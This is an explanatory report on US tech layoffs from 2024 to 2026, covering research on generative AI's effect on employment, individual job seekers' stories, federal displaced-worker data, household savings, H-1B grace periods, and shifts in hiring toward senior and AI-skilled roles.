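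Their paper on null results examines what such findings can rule out for workers of all ages. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would be only about 2% lower. The difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI would be larger, but still hard to detect in a survey with a margin of error of 5% or 6%.

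| Comparison that Meng and Chen reran | Job losses per 10% of work time done with AI, if every saved hour became a job cut | Largest losses the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab (to early 2026) | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Chandar (to early 2025) | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The Budget Lab at Yale regularly checks for an effect of AI on employment and, like Chandar, has found no clear one. In both rows, the data are consistent with slightly larger job losses than the worst case in the middle column. The results could mean that AI has eliminated no jobs, or that employers have turned all the time it saved into job cuts. The calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure, which may not be true. Meng and Chen also chose their method after the null results were known.

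### Data from after coding agents improved

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. They couldn't finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day until 2026, so most of this research describes the effect of weaker tools. The studies by Tucker and Chandar and the paper by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger have no data from 2026.

| Comparison | Ages | Data through | Relative change in exposed jobs |
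|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen, household survey | 22 to 25 | September 2026 | About −12% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payroll data | 22 to 25 | June 2026 | −19% |
| Yale Budget Lab, rerun by Meng and Chen | 18 to 64 | March 2026 | +1% (−5% to +8%) |
| Meng and Chen, employer records | 22 to 24 | December 2025 | About −16% |
| Tucker, employer records | 22 to 24 | June 2025 | −12% |
| Chandar, rerun by Meng and Chen | 18 to 64 | March 2025 | +1% (−5% to +6%) |

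In the household survey, the relative decline among young workers was about 2% up to June 2025 and about 12% between July 2025 and September 2026. This apparently sudden change doesn't necessarily mean that better AI agents had started to replace beginners.

The payroll data don't support that reading. In those data, the gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, after 32 months, and it grew by four more points over the next 11 months, a slightly slower pace. More likely, the survey missed much of the earlier decline. Companies may need more than a few months to change their hiring plans, so it is too early to rule out a larger effect from day-long agents.

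The survey's 12% is also uncertain, because it falls to about 2%, which could easily be chance, when Meng and Chen weight every combination of occupation and state equally, regardless of how many people it contains. Young people's employment in exposed jobs barely changed, while their employment in other jobs grew about 8% and employment of 30- to 49-year-olds in exposed jobs grew about 9%. The survey therefore resembles region C in the invented example more than region B.

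### Experienced workers and jobs outside engineering

The laid-off people in the news are often in their thirties, forties or fifties, and many worked in sales, design, support or management. But the payroll data show no comparable decline for experienced workers as a group. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the household survey, the relative decline was about 12% for ages 22 to 25, 8% for ages 26 to 29 and close to zero for ages 30 to 34. The estimated decline for ages 50 to 54 was about 4%, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether it was real.

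Employment of young customer service representatives fell much as it did for young developers, while employment of older representatives grew. Employment of young marketing and sales managers also fell, but by less. In occupations with few college graduates, however, the employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect some support staff less than it protects engineers.

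These figures can't show what happened to any particular person who was laid off. If tech companies lay off 100 engineers in their forties and banks hire 110 other engineers of the same age, employment in that group rises by ten, even if none of the 100 finds work. The payroll study also measures only base pay, and it found little difference in base pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Its data would show no loss for an engineer who leaves Meta for a job with the same salary but no shares.

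A few findings suggest that AI affects experienced workers. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers, not just beginners, is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Hyman and colleagues (2026) studied California unemployment insurance claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. These workers are the closest match to the people in the layoff stories, and the finding is one of the few about layoffs rather than hiring.

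Job advertisements changed for senior staff too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analyzed 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025, using a language model to judge how many of the tasks in each one AI could speed up. From late 2023, employers advertised fewer of the most exposed jobs and rewrote the tasks in the jobs they still advertised. Senior postings shifted earlier than junior ones, mostly because employers changed which jobs they advertised. Experienced workers could therefore find fewer openings for familiar roles even while total employment in their age group was growing. The study tracks the mix of advertised jobs but doesn't measure how many people were hired.

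For most mid-career workers, a general shortage of openings is a better-supported explanation than AI for trouble finding work. The hiring rate in the payroll data has fallen since 2022 in every age group, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that aren't. People are also leaving their jobs less often, so fewer jobs open up. Workers who kept their jobs have hardly noticed, but the shortage makes a layoff much harder on those who lose theirs.

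## Spring 2026: looking for work after a tech layoff

Two Los Angeles Times reports in spring 2026 described people affected by this shortage of openings. In March, Wong interviewed Joseph Tinner, who had moved easily from Verizon to Fitbit to Workday but was still looking for work almost a year after losing the Workday job. In May, *AI, layoffs and the worsening job market for California tech workers* covered four more people.

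| Person | Age | Last tech job | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Tinner | 59 | Product instructor, Workday | Hundreds of applications, and some beer-pouring for fun |
| Basem Istanbouli | 33 | Account manager, Google | Over a year of searching, and a hiking group |
| Jason Zhang | 25 | Software engineer, Google | Videos about the layoff, and months of interview practice |
| Kira Martins | 36 | Digital asset management, Snap | Rest and a trip to India before most of her applications |
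| Bruce Bowers | 64 | Product manager, Oracle | Retirement |

Zhang grew up in an immigrant family and chose software engineering because it looked stable. He joined Google in 2022 and lost the job in 2026. His video about the layoff went viral and he now has more than 54,000 followers on Instagram, but he still wants a mid-level engineering job. Martins, who had survived several rounds of cuts at Snap, had savings and was in no hurry to find work. Bowers had worked in tech for more than 40 years and was close to retirement, so he retired early and started helping at his church.

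All five had worked for well-known companies, and only Zhang was a software engineer. None had a new tech job when the articles appeared, but only Tinner and Istanbouli had searched for a long time without success. Zhang was still preparing, Martins planned to apply later in the year and Bowers had stopped working. The newspaper's evidence that people can't find jobs therefore comes mainly from two of the five, from recruiters and from posts on LinkedIn. Some of those posting had been out of work for more than two years and had lost their homes or savings.

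Istanbouli reached final interview rounds "very often" but never got an offer. In December 2025, about 11 months after Google laid him off, he started a group called (un)PTO, a pun on "paid time off". It began with weekly hikes around the Bay Area, which sometimes attract more than 90 people, according to The Independent's *Hikes, gambling, and moving to India* (2026). By May the group had about 600 members, who also share job tips and contacts.

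### From application to offer

Two recruiters told the Los Angeles Times how hiring had changed. Robert Lucido works for Magnit, which helps tech companies manage contractors, and Paul Flaharty works for the staffing firm Robert Half.

Companies now combine jobs that used to be separate, and they also ask for AI skills. Suppose a company combines a design job with a data analysis job, and 1,000 people apply. If 300 can do each job and the two skills are unrelated, about 90 can do both. If half of those also have the required AI experience, about 45 qualify. They face less competition than before, but another 465 applicants who could have done at least one of the old jobs don't qualify for the new one. Flaharty advises learning the skills that new AI-related jobs require.

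Laid-off workers also compete with people who already have jobs. Juan Ruiz, a manager in California with AI skills and more than ten years in technology, has sent hundreds of applications since October 2024 in search of better pay and heard nothing back, according to Mena's *AI is booming on the West Coast*. One former big-tech employee sent more than 8,000 applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). People send so many partly because applying online is easy, and the volume makes each application less likely to get attention.

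Applicants then go through several rounds of interviews, with more people competing for each job. The added competition helps explain how someone as strong as Istanbouli can keep failing at the last stage. If every final round has four equally good candidates, someone who reaches five final rounds has a 24% chance of getting no offer. With eight finalists in each round, the same person's chance of getting no offer rises to 51%.

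Employers can take up to six months to fill a full-time job, Lucido said, and the salaries they offer have been dropping. So many people are available that employers can wait for exactly the person they want.

Istanbouli concluded that applying isn't enough and that candidates need someone inside the company to bring them to a hiring manager's attention. (un)PTO tries to supply these contacts, since members who find jobs can refer others. But referrals don't create openings, so if a company hires one member on the recommendation of another, someone without a contact there misses out. The group can therefore help its members a great deal without reducing the number of unemployed tech workers.

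### How many find work

In 2022, before that year's layoffs had fully affected the job market, laid-off tech workers usually found new jobs quickly. Fortune (2022) cited a Revelio Labs finding that 72% had new jobs within three months and a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter that put the share at 79%. ZipRecruiter's figure is too high because it surveyed only people who had recently started a job, which left out everyone still looking.

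There is no equally direct figure for 2026, but job searches nationwide have become longer. *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (Horsley, 2026) reports that nearly four in ten people use up their unemployment benefits before they find work. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, so a six-month search is now common among people who claim them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), based on a survey held every two years, is the best official source on what happens after a layoff. It covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their position. The main results are for the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years. In January 2026, 66.1% of them were working, almost the same as the 65.7% in the survey two years earlier.

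The table gives the results for the groups closest to Silicon Valley's laid-off workers. The last column is a rough estimate, assuming each person in the sample represents about 3,300 people.

| Group | Working | Looking for work | Neither | People in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 1,000 |
| Lost a job in information | 76.8% | 8.1% | 15.1% | 30 |
| Lost a job in professional and technical services | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% | 120 |
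| Ages 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% | 660 |
| Ages 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% | 230 |
| Pacific states | 69.2% | 9.7% | 21.1% | 190 |

Both industry groups include tech workers, but the first also includes film crews, and the second includes lawyers and accountants. One group did better than average and the other worse, so the survey doesn't show whether tech workers as a whole find jobs more easily than other people. The information figure is especially uncertain because the sample had only about 30 people, which makes the margin of error at least 12 percentage points in either direction.

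Age makes a clearer difference. In the age group that includes Tinner, who is 59, 57% had found work, compared with 73% of people aged 25 to 54. Part of the gap comes from older people who chose to retire, as Bowers did, but older people were also more likely to still be looking for work.

The survey records each person's situation on one date, so it doesn't measure how long a search takes. Someone who lost a job in early 2023 had almost three years to find another, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had a few weeks. If typical searches had lengthened from three months to six, the share of people working would have dropped only slightly. The survey also ended before the layoffs of 2026.

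More recent evidence from California is mixed. The state's unemployment rate was 5.2% in June, among the highest in the country, but Sarah Bohn of the Public Policy Institute of California told CalMatters that many laid-off tech workers find jobs "in pretty quick succession". She also said that technology has one of the lowest unemployment rates of any industry, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Bay Area Tech Layoffs Have Yet to Trigger Recession Worries*. However, people who gave up on tech and took other work don't count as unemployed.

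Unemployment claims have risen among California graduates in AI-exposed jobs. But California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* found no statewide surge in claims from such jobs through May 2026, though the Bay Area stood out. Claims data miss the self-employed, gig workers and anyone who never files (The Next Web, 2026). A highly paid engineer with a large severance payment may well not bother to file for a small weekly benefit.

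Lisa Simon of Revelio considers the slowdown in hiring a bigger change than the layoffs, but she also points out that far more people still work in tech than lose their jobs (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*). Her point fits both Bohn's view and the Los Angeles Times stories. Most tech workers are not laid off in any given month, and many who lose a job find another, but others can search for much longer than they would have in 2022.

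### Pay in the next job

The share of people who find work hasn't changed much, but more of them now earn less than they did in their old jobs. Among people in the federal survey who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62% two years earlier. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20% or more.

The figures again differ for the industries that employ tech workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 57% of people who had lost jobs in professional and business services matched or beat their old pay, while 30% earned at least a fifth less. In information, the figures were 60% and 2%, but they are based on only about 14 people, too few to be reliable.

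Like the payroll data, the survey most likely leaves out pay in shares. If an engineer went from $200,000 a year plus $100,000 in shares to $200,000 and no shares, it would probably record no pay cut, even though total pay had fallen by a third.

Revelio's figures also suggest that pay has deteriorated. Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) reports that tech workers who changed jobs during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 received average raises of 18.6% if they stayed in tech and 12% if they left. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 40% of white-collar workers who switched jobs were taking pay cuts of more than 10%, the highest share in at least a decade. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first report gives averages for tech workers and the second gives a share of all white-collar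 workers. Both also include people who left their jobs voluntarily and probably had a better offer, so the results for laid-off workers alone may be worse.

### Which job seekers reporters meet

News stories about layoffs overrepresent long job searches, even when reporters pick job seekers at random. Suppose companies lay off 100 people every month, of whom 70 find work after two months and 30 take a year. At any moment, 140 of the quick searchers and 360 of the slow ones are looking for work. A reporter visiting a job seekers' group would then find that 72% of its members were slow searchers, although only 30% of laid-off workers are. Reporters who find people through (un)PTO hikes or LinkedIn posts asking for help would see the same bias.

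People who found work in a few weeks have little reason to join a hiking group or talk to a newspaper. Reporters also tend to look for former employees of famous companies, whose layoffs make a better story. They also find people who post about their lives online, as Zhang does.

But reporters also miss some of the people in the most trouble. Someone who depends on a severance agreement may be afraid to speak. A longtime Salesforce employee talked to Wong only anonymously for this reason. The employee said the company had dropped its old commitment to its staff after it came under pressure in 2023 to raise profits. Neither Los Angeles Times article discusses workers on visas, who have the least time to find a job. Contractors also get less attention than employees, though they often lose their jobs first. Elbert Nguyen, a 25-year-old contract technician at the chip company AMD, told The Independent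 that he had received no severance. He lived with his parents and hoped to find another job within two months.

The individual stories therefore show what a long search is like, but they are poor evidence of how common one is. The federal survey is better for that, though it counts a person as working whether the new job is at Apple or driving a bus.

### Leaving tech, or its permanent jobs

Most tech workers who leave the industry probably change careers less completely than news stories suggest. By mid-2023, more than 60% of tech workers who changed jobs were going to companies outside tech, up from about half before the layoffs, according to Revelio. Schools and universities gained the most, and defense, energy and financial companies also took a larger share. These employers also need engineers, analysts and product managers, so many who moved could use their existing skills. Junior staff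 were more likely than senior staff to leave the industry.

Others start again in a new trade. In Seattle, Brett Burden handled crisis communication for Microsoft as a contractor, lost that job, spent a year finding another contract there and lost that one in 2023. He had no college degree and was competing with people who had years more experience, so he trained as a heating and air-conditioning technician. Nickelsburg's *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* reports that he now earns more than he did in tech. Tech companies are cutting staff to pay for data centers, which have increased demand for his new trade.

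Daniel DePaolo worked as a software engineer for 20 years, went through several layoffs and then quit a stressful job. He now drives a shuttle bus for Microsoft employees, who are usually surprised to learn that he is an engineer. He has thought about going back to engineering but worries that AI will make coding obsolete.

A trade may not pay a software engineer more, despite Burden's success. Contractors without degrees usually earn much less than engineers with 20 years' experience, so Burden had less income to lose. Apprentices also start on trainee wages. Jacob Sandy, who was considering an electrician's apprenticeship after months of looking for software work, told Capital & Main (2026) that such trades "seem to always be in demand".

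Past experience suggests that retraining helps, though not by much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes a study in which Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 Americans. Those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over three percentage points more. In the ten years after the layoff, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. Those who took a vocational or technical course within three years regained about two percentage points of that growth and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again.

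People who enroll in courses may be more determined or have more savings than those who don't, so the courses may have helped less than this. Goldman also found that younger, college-educated workers in cities lost about half as much as others, which is encouraging for someone like Zhang. But the study covers earlier technologies, which mainly replaced routine work, and it looks at people who lost a job, not new graduates who can't get a first one.

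Some laid-off tech workers take temporary contract work. Jonathan Denno, a software tester in Santa Clara, lost his job in January after more than a decade at a financial technology company. He spent more than half of his working time on training and the rest on job applications, and by May he had a contract role at Apple. For others, contract work can be a much larger step down. A former senior manager whom Black Enterprise calls Scott accepted a six-month job as a contract technician and expected it to set his career back five years.

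An engineering manager in his late thirties, who had worked on AI projects at a well-known company, went through more than 50 rounds of interviews at companies including Meta, LinkedIn and Amazon. He then joined a start-up for less than a third of his old pay, partly to keep learning about AI. He told The Independent that he planned to move his family back to India in 2027, where the cost of living would be a third or less and his savings could last until he retired. His experience shows that having worked on AI projects isn't enough to put someone in the small group that frontier labs compete for.

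Among people in the federal survey who had lost full-time jobs in professional and business services and were working again, about 14% were self-employed, compared with 8% across all industries. The self-employed include people who founded companies, but probably far more freelancers and consultants.

Retirement is possible only for people near retirement age or with large savings, and it has become less common among older men who lose a job. About 20% of displaced men aged 55 to 64 were neither working nor looking for work in January 2026, down from 37% two years earlier. The figures don't show whether more of them wanted to work or could no longer afford to stop.

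### How long a household can wait

A laid-off worker can hold out for a good job only as long as their money lasts. California's unemployment benefits add little, at $40 to $450 a week, according to the state's Employment Development Department. At the maximum rate, 26 weeks of benefits come to $11,700.

A hypothetical Bay Area household has one earner, who made $180,000 a year and worked at the company for four years. After cutting back, the household spends $8,000 a month: $3,800 on rent, $1,800 on health insurance that the employer used to subsidize, and $2,400 on everything else. It has $40,000 in savings. Under Meta's 2022 terms, severance would be 24 weeks' pay, which is about $83,000, or roughly $54,000 after tax. In the last column, a partner also brings home $4,000 a month.

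| Money available | Total | One earner | With a working partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | $40,000 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Savings and benefits | $51,700 | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Savings, benefits and severance | $105,700 | 13 months | 26 months |

The maximum benefit covers less than a quarter of this household's spending and lets it search for only six more weeks. Severance adds almost seven months. Without severance, the money would run out soon after six months, which is how long Lucido says an employer can take to fill a single job. A search as long as Istanbouli's would use up all the money even with severance, unless someone else in the household was earning, as Istanbouli's wife is from her job in tech design.

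Savings also affect which offers people accept, so two equally good engineers could end up with quite different careers because one has more saved. Suppose a worker can start a $150,000 job now or wait three months for one at the old salary of $180,000. Waiting costs $37,500 in lost pay, less $5,850 in unemployment benefits, which the higher salary would make up in almost 13 months. That is worthwhile if the better job is certain. If the chance of getting it is only 50%, a household with enough money for five months should probably take the lower offer, while one with enough for two years can take the risk.

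Jeff Bellisario, who runs the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, told CalMatters that generous severance and a strong stock market were giving laid-off tech workers more time. But Matt Carter, the former project manager in Portland, sold his house soon after losing his job. Jessica Bryant, a software engineer in Virginia whom Accenture laid off in September 2025, was about to lose her state voucher for day care unless she found work. Her one-year-old daughter was seeing a speech therapist at the day care.

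Foreign workers can face a much earlier deadline. An H-1B visa lets a US employer hire a foreign specialist, and the worker's right to stay depends on the job. Since 2017, people who lose such a job have generally been able to stay for up to 60 days, or until their permitted stay expires if that is sooner, according to the law firm Seyfarth. They can stay longer if a new employer files a petition for them within that time, according to National Law Review. They can also stay longer if they apply for another immigration status or, in compelling circumstances, a special work permit. Switching to visitor status gives them more time to search, but visitors can't work.

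The 60-day period for visa holders is only a third of the six months that an employer may take to hire someone. But it normally starts when employment officially ends, so advance notice gives them more time to look for work. Meta's Washington staff stopped work on May 20 and remained employees until July 22. A visa holder among them would have had until about September 20, four months after stopping work.

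The household with $105,700 could support itself for 13 months, but on an H-1B visa it might have to leave the country with most of that money unspent. The visa also rules out many alternatives to tech work, such as driving a bus or training as an air-conditioning technician, because an H-1B job must be in a specialty occupation that normally requires a degree. KQED (2026) reported that a speaker at a July 2026 rally outside Google's offices said some employees had lost their visa sponsorship in layoffs and were at risk of having to leave the United States.

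By August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had asked the White House budget office to review a proposal to abolish the 60-day grace period, according to Drexel University's *Potential Elimination of the 60-Day Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Under such a rule, a worker would generally need a new sponsor, or another legal basis for staying, by the last day of the old job.

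## June to December 2026: who was still cut and who was hired

Tech companies announced 6,949 job cuts in November 2026, down from 33,361 in April. Their total for the year through November was 178,450, up 16% from the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld's monthly report for Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Most of that increase came before May. From May to November, the companies announced about 93,000 cuts, only about 4% more than a year earlier, and November's figure was 44% lower than in November 2025.

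Over the same 11 months, announced cuts in all industries fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped 92%, and most of the rest came from retail and warehousing, so it doesn't indicate the trend in tech. Tech's share of all announced cuts doubled from 13% to 26%, mainly because other employers were cutting less. Cuts in financial technology, which Challenger counts separately, more than tripled to 15,034. Including them would put the increase in tech cuts at about 23%.

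Bloomberg counted WARN notices for more than 14,500 Bay Area tech workers in the year to June, nearly double the number a year before, yet mass layoffs inside San Francisco fell 49%. Both figures can be true because the city is only one of the region's nine counties. Meta made up more than a fifth of the 14,500, and at least 2,525 of its 3,196 cuts were in Menlo Park and Sunnyvale, outside the city. The table uses Bloomberg's regional total, but its figures for the city are invented.

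| Workers in WARN notices | Year before | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2,000 | 1,020 | −49% |
| Other eight counties | 5,300 | 13,480 | +154% |
| Bay Area | 7,300 | 14,500 | +99% |

A San Francisco resident who commuted to Menlo Park would have gained nothing from the city's improvement.

Nationally, few people were losing jobs, but few were getting them either. New claims for unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 a week for two weeks in a row in September, according to macromostly's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026). But hiring was near its level of 11 years earlier, although the labor force had grown by nearly 13 million people, according to the June snapshot from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according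 to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%.

### Which tech workers companies wanted

*State of the tech job market* (Lenny Rachitsky, 2026) combines two private datasets. TrueUp counts job openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. Live Data Technologies tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals, and its hiring figures here cover only the United States.

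Product managers, who decide what a product should do and coordinate the people building it, were doing best. In November, companies had more openings for them than at any time in nearly four years, 75% above the low of March 2023. Their share of hiring in the five core tech roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. The number hired would still have fallen if total hiring in the five roles dropped by more than 24%, and Rachitsky found hiring flat or declining in all five.

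Engineering openings grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but only 2.5% in the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 in 2022. The decline looks especially steep because the hiring surge peaked in 2022.

| Engineers hired | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US companies (Rachitsky) | 2022 | −53% |
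| US companies (Rachitsky) | January 2024 | −17% |
| 12 large tech companies (SignalFire) | 2019 | −11% |

The last row comes from the *State of Talent Report* (2026) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Total hiring at those 12 companies, which include Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon, was down 25% from 2019, while engineers' share of hiring had risen from 46% to 55%. Hiring of everyone else had therefore fallen by about 37%. SignalFire found that designers and marketers were hit harder than engineers, and Rachitsky put design at a record low. This helps explain why so many of the laid-off people in the Los Angeles Times stories came from jobs outside engineering.

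Experience mattered as much as occupation. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% of advertisements for software developers were for senior jobs and 4.5% for beginners, according to a July analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). An algorithm classifies each job by its tasks and requirements. Senior jobs typically require at least five years' experience and either specialized knowledge or responsibility for strategy. Mid-level jobs require two to four years' experience.

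Between 2019 and 2025, the mid-level share of tech job advertisements fell by 7.7 percentage points, while the entry-level share fell by just over one point and the senior share rose by nine. That is bad news for someone like Jason Zhang, the former Google engineer who was looking for a mid-level job.

Companies had advertised few entry-level jobs to begin with, but their hiring of beginners still fell sharply. The 12 companies in SignalFire's data hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, and early-stage start-ups about 76% fewer, according to Northeastern University. Big companies recruit many graduates through internships and campus visits, so much of this decline probably doesn't show up in job advertisements.

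### More openings, fewer hires

Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44% in Rachitsky's data while hires have fallen 17%. Both can happen because openings are counted at a single moment, while hires are counted over a period, such as a month. A job that stays open for four months appears in four monthly counts of openings but produces at most one hire.

If every post ends in a hire, the number of open posts equals monthly hires multiplied by the number of months each post stays open.

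| Invented job market | Hires per month | Months a post stays open | Open posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Same hires, slower hiring | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Rachitsky's percentages | 83 | 3.47 | 288 |

In the second row, openings have doubled although companies are hiring the same number of people as before. In the third row, hires are down 17% and openings are up 44%, so jobs must be staying open almost 75% longer.

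The real increase may be smaller, because the openings figures are worldwide and run to November 2026, while the hires figures cover only the US and end in April. If companies were advertising many more jobs in India, for example, openings could rise without any American job staying open longer. Still, Indeed Hiring Lab's *Hiring Lab Chartbook Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026) shows that US jobs are taking longer to fill, though that figure covers every occupation.

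### Are engineers scarce, or are employers pickier?

Rachitsky reads the gap as a sign that good engineers are getting harder to hire, and some employers agree. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz (2026) interviewed more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders in several countries. Managers in the US complained that they could hardly find engineering managers or very senior engineers. A recruiter at a large cloud company had 20 openings for people who build software that runs across many machines. An engineer at a start-up said that the people companies most want are staying in good jobs they already have.

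But the number of applicants is evidence against a general shortage of workers. One start-up in Seattle received 800 résumés in three months for a single engineering post, and its head of engineering said they came from people with solid skills who had worked at Microsoft, Amazon and similar companies. Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told Fortune (2026) that employers with that much choice can ask for more years of experience and have little reason to hire a beginner. The hiring times Indeed reported also rose as the job market weakened, when workers should have been easier to find.

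Pay helps tell the two explanations apart, because employers who are short of engineers should offer them more. Orosz heard that companies were demanding more of candidates and offering lower pay, except for AI engineers and at AI companies. This suggests that AI engineers are scarce and that most other engineers face pickier employers.

Jobs also stay open because employers can't pick out the good candidates. DuckBill Group, which was hiring software engineers, gets about 1,000 applications a day. Its chief executive, Mike Julian, told Orosz that perhaps two of them are relevant and that he has mostly stopped looking at applications seriously. His recent hires came through personal contacts or messages on LinkedIn. Other managers described polished résumés, written with AI, from people who couldn't discuss the work in an interview.

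Applications have risen 239% since ChatGPT's release, according to figures in Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026) from a podcast interview with the head of Greenhouse, a recruiting software company. Even if hiring had stayed the same, that increase would cut the chance that any one application leads to a job by about 70%. Applicants respond by sending more applications, which makes employers read fewer of them. A suitable engineer can then go months without a reply while the post stays open. About one in five of the people Orosz heard from described how hard it was to get any response.

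Openings for tech recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, which Rachitsky sees as a hopeful sign. Companies might be preparing to hire more engineers, though they might also need the recruiters to sort through applications.

Some posts may never lead to a hire. Companies can advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, to collect résumés or to look as if they are growing. Employers have little reason to admit this, so it is hard to establish how many such posts there are. In the invented job market, if genuine posts still closed after two months, 83 hires a month would account for 166 open posts. The other 122 of the 288, or 42%, would have to lead nowhere. That seems too many for deliberate deception alone, but companies also drop jobs they once meant to fill. Meta dropped 6,000 roles in April, and one engineer told Orosz about an interview that was called off, apparently because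 the team had been laid off.

Most of the gap probably comes from pickier employers and the large number of applications, with real shortages in a few specialties. More openings are therefore weak evidence that laid-off engineers can find jobs more easily.

### What employers mean by AI skills

Employers are quickly adding mentions of AI to their job advertisements. Software development advertisements on Indeed rose 14% in the year to April 2026, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). For every 100 advertisements a year earlier, there were then 114, about 60 of which didn't mention AI. Advertisements without AI had therefore declined, unless at least 40 of the original 100 already mentioned it. At the end of June, software advertisements were still about 27% below their February 2020 level.

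The split was already visible at the end of 2025. Tech job postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while tech postings overall were 34% below theirs (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). A posting counts as mentioning AI if it contains any term from a list that includes "machine learning", "data science", "large language models" and "Chat GPT", so the count covers work from training a model to writing marketing copy with a chatbot. About 15% of marketing postings and 9% of human resources postings mentioned AI. Some of the growth may also come from old jobs described in new wording.

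| What the job involves | Typical requirement | Can a laid-off tech worker learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools in an existing job | Familiarity with chatbots or coding agents | Yes, often within weeks |
| Building software on top of existing models | Experience with real products | An engineer can, but proving it is harder |
| Installing AI at a customer's business | The same, plus skill with customers | Some engineers and technical consultants can |
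| Training the most capable models | Experience at a frontier lab | Rarely |

Learning to use the tools is worthwhile, but it gives little advantage once most applicants have done it. The better-paid jobs, in the second and third rows, require engineers to know how to supply a model with the right documents, test whether its answers are good enough and run it at a reasonable cost. A programmer can learn these techniques from courses and by building something, but employers want evidence that the person has made such a system work for real users, which usually comes from a job.

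Many applicants try to skip that step. A British head of engineering told Orosz that people with barely mid-level skills were filling their résumés with the right terms, calling themselves senior AI engineers and asking for £90,000 to £140,000. An engineer at Apple, who already had skills that AI infrastructure companies needed, applied to them without any contacts and got two offers, with a large raise over Apple's pay for the same level. Laid-off people with experience close to AI, such as running large computer systems or handling data, therefore have a better chance of moving into AI jobs than salespeople or designers.

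The technical lead of a young Los Angeles start-up said they would rather hire someone with good judgment who is "behind" on AI than someone with an elaborate collection of AI tools.

Forward-deployed engineers do the work in the third row. They work inside a customer's business, connecting AI software to its data and adapting it until the staff can use it. The job suits people who can program and deal with clients, so it is one of the more promising options for experienced tech workers. Orosz found that demand for them was surging. One former forward-deployed engineer with about two years' experience working on language model applications was turning down companies they "would have once killed to work at".

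AI jobs are still a small part of the market despite surging demand. Only 5.9% of US job advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI in any way in June 2026, although that was a record. In 2025, 1% of companies posted 90% of such advertisements and 95% posted none, according to Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*. People who retrain for AI jobs will therefore often end up applying to the same companies.

### Pay for AI skills outside the research elite

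*As AI threatens to replace tech jobs, startups are desperate* (Fore, 2026) reports that venture-backed start-ups were offering software engineers a median base salary of $200,000, up 25% from 2022. A few new computer science graduates were getting offers above $300,000, according to Chris Vasquez, who runs a recruiting firm for start-ups and so sees the most sought-after candidates. The average starting salary for 2026 computer science graduates who found jobs was expected to be about $81,500, up 7% in a year.

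Some companies add bonuses. The AI start-up Serval offered new engineers a $30,000 signing bonus as it tried to fill 100 posts in autumn 2026, and it paid employees the same amount for a successful referral, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). Paying both for all 100 posts would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of the yearly average of Matt Deitke's package at Meta. A referral payment that large makes sense if employers have stopped trusting applications from strangers. It also makes having a friend at the company even more useful to a job seeker.

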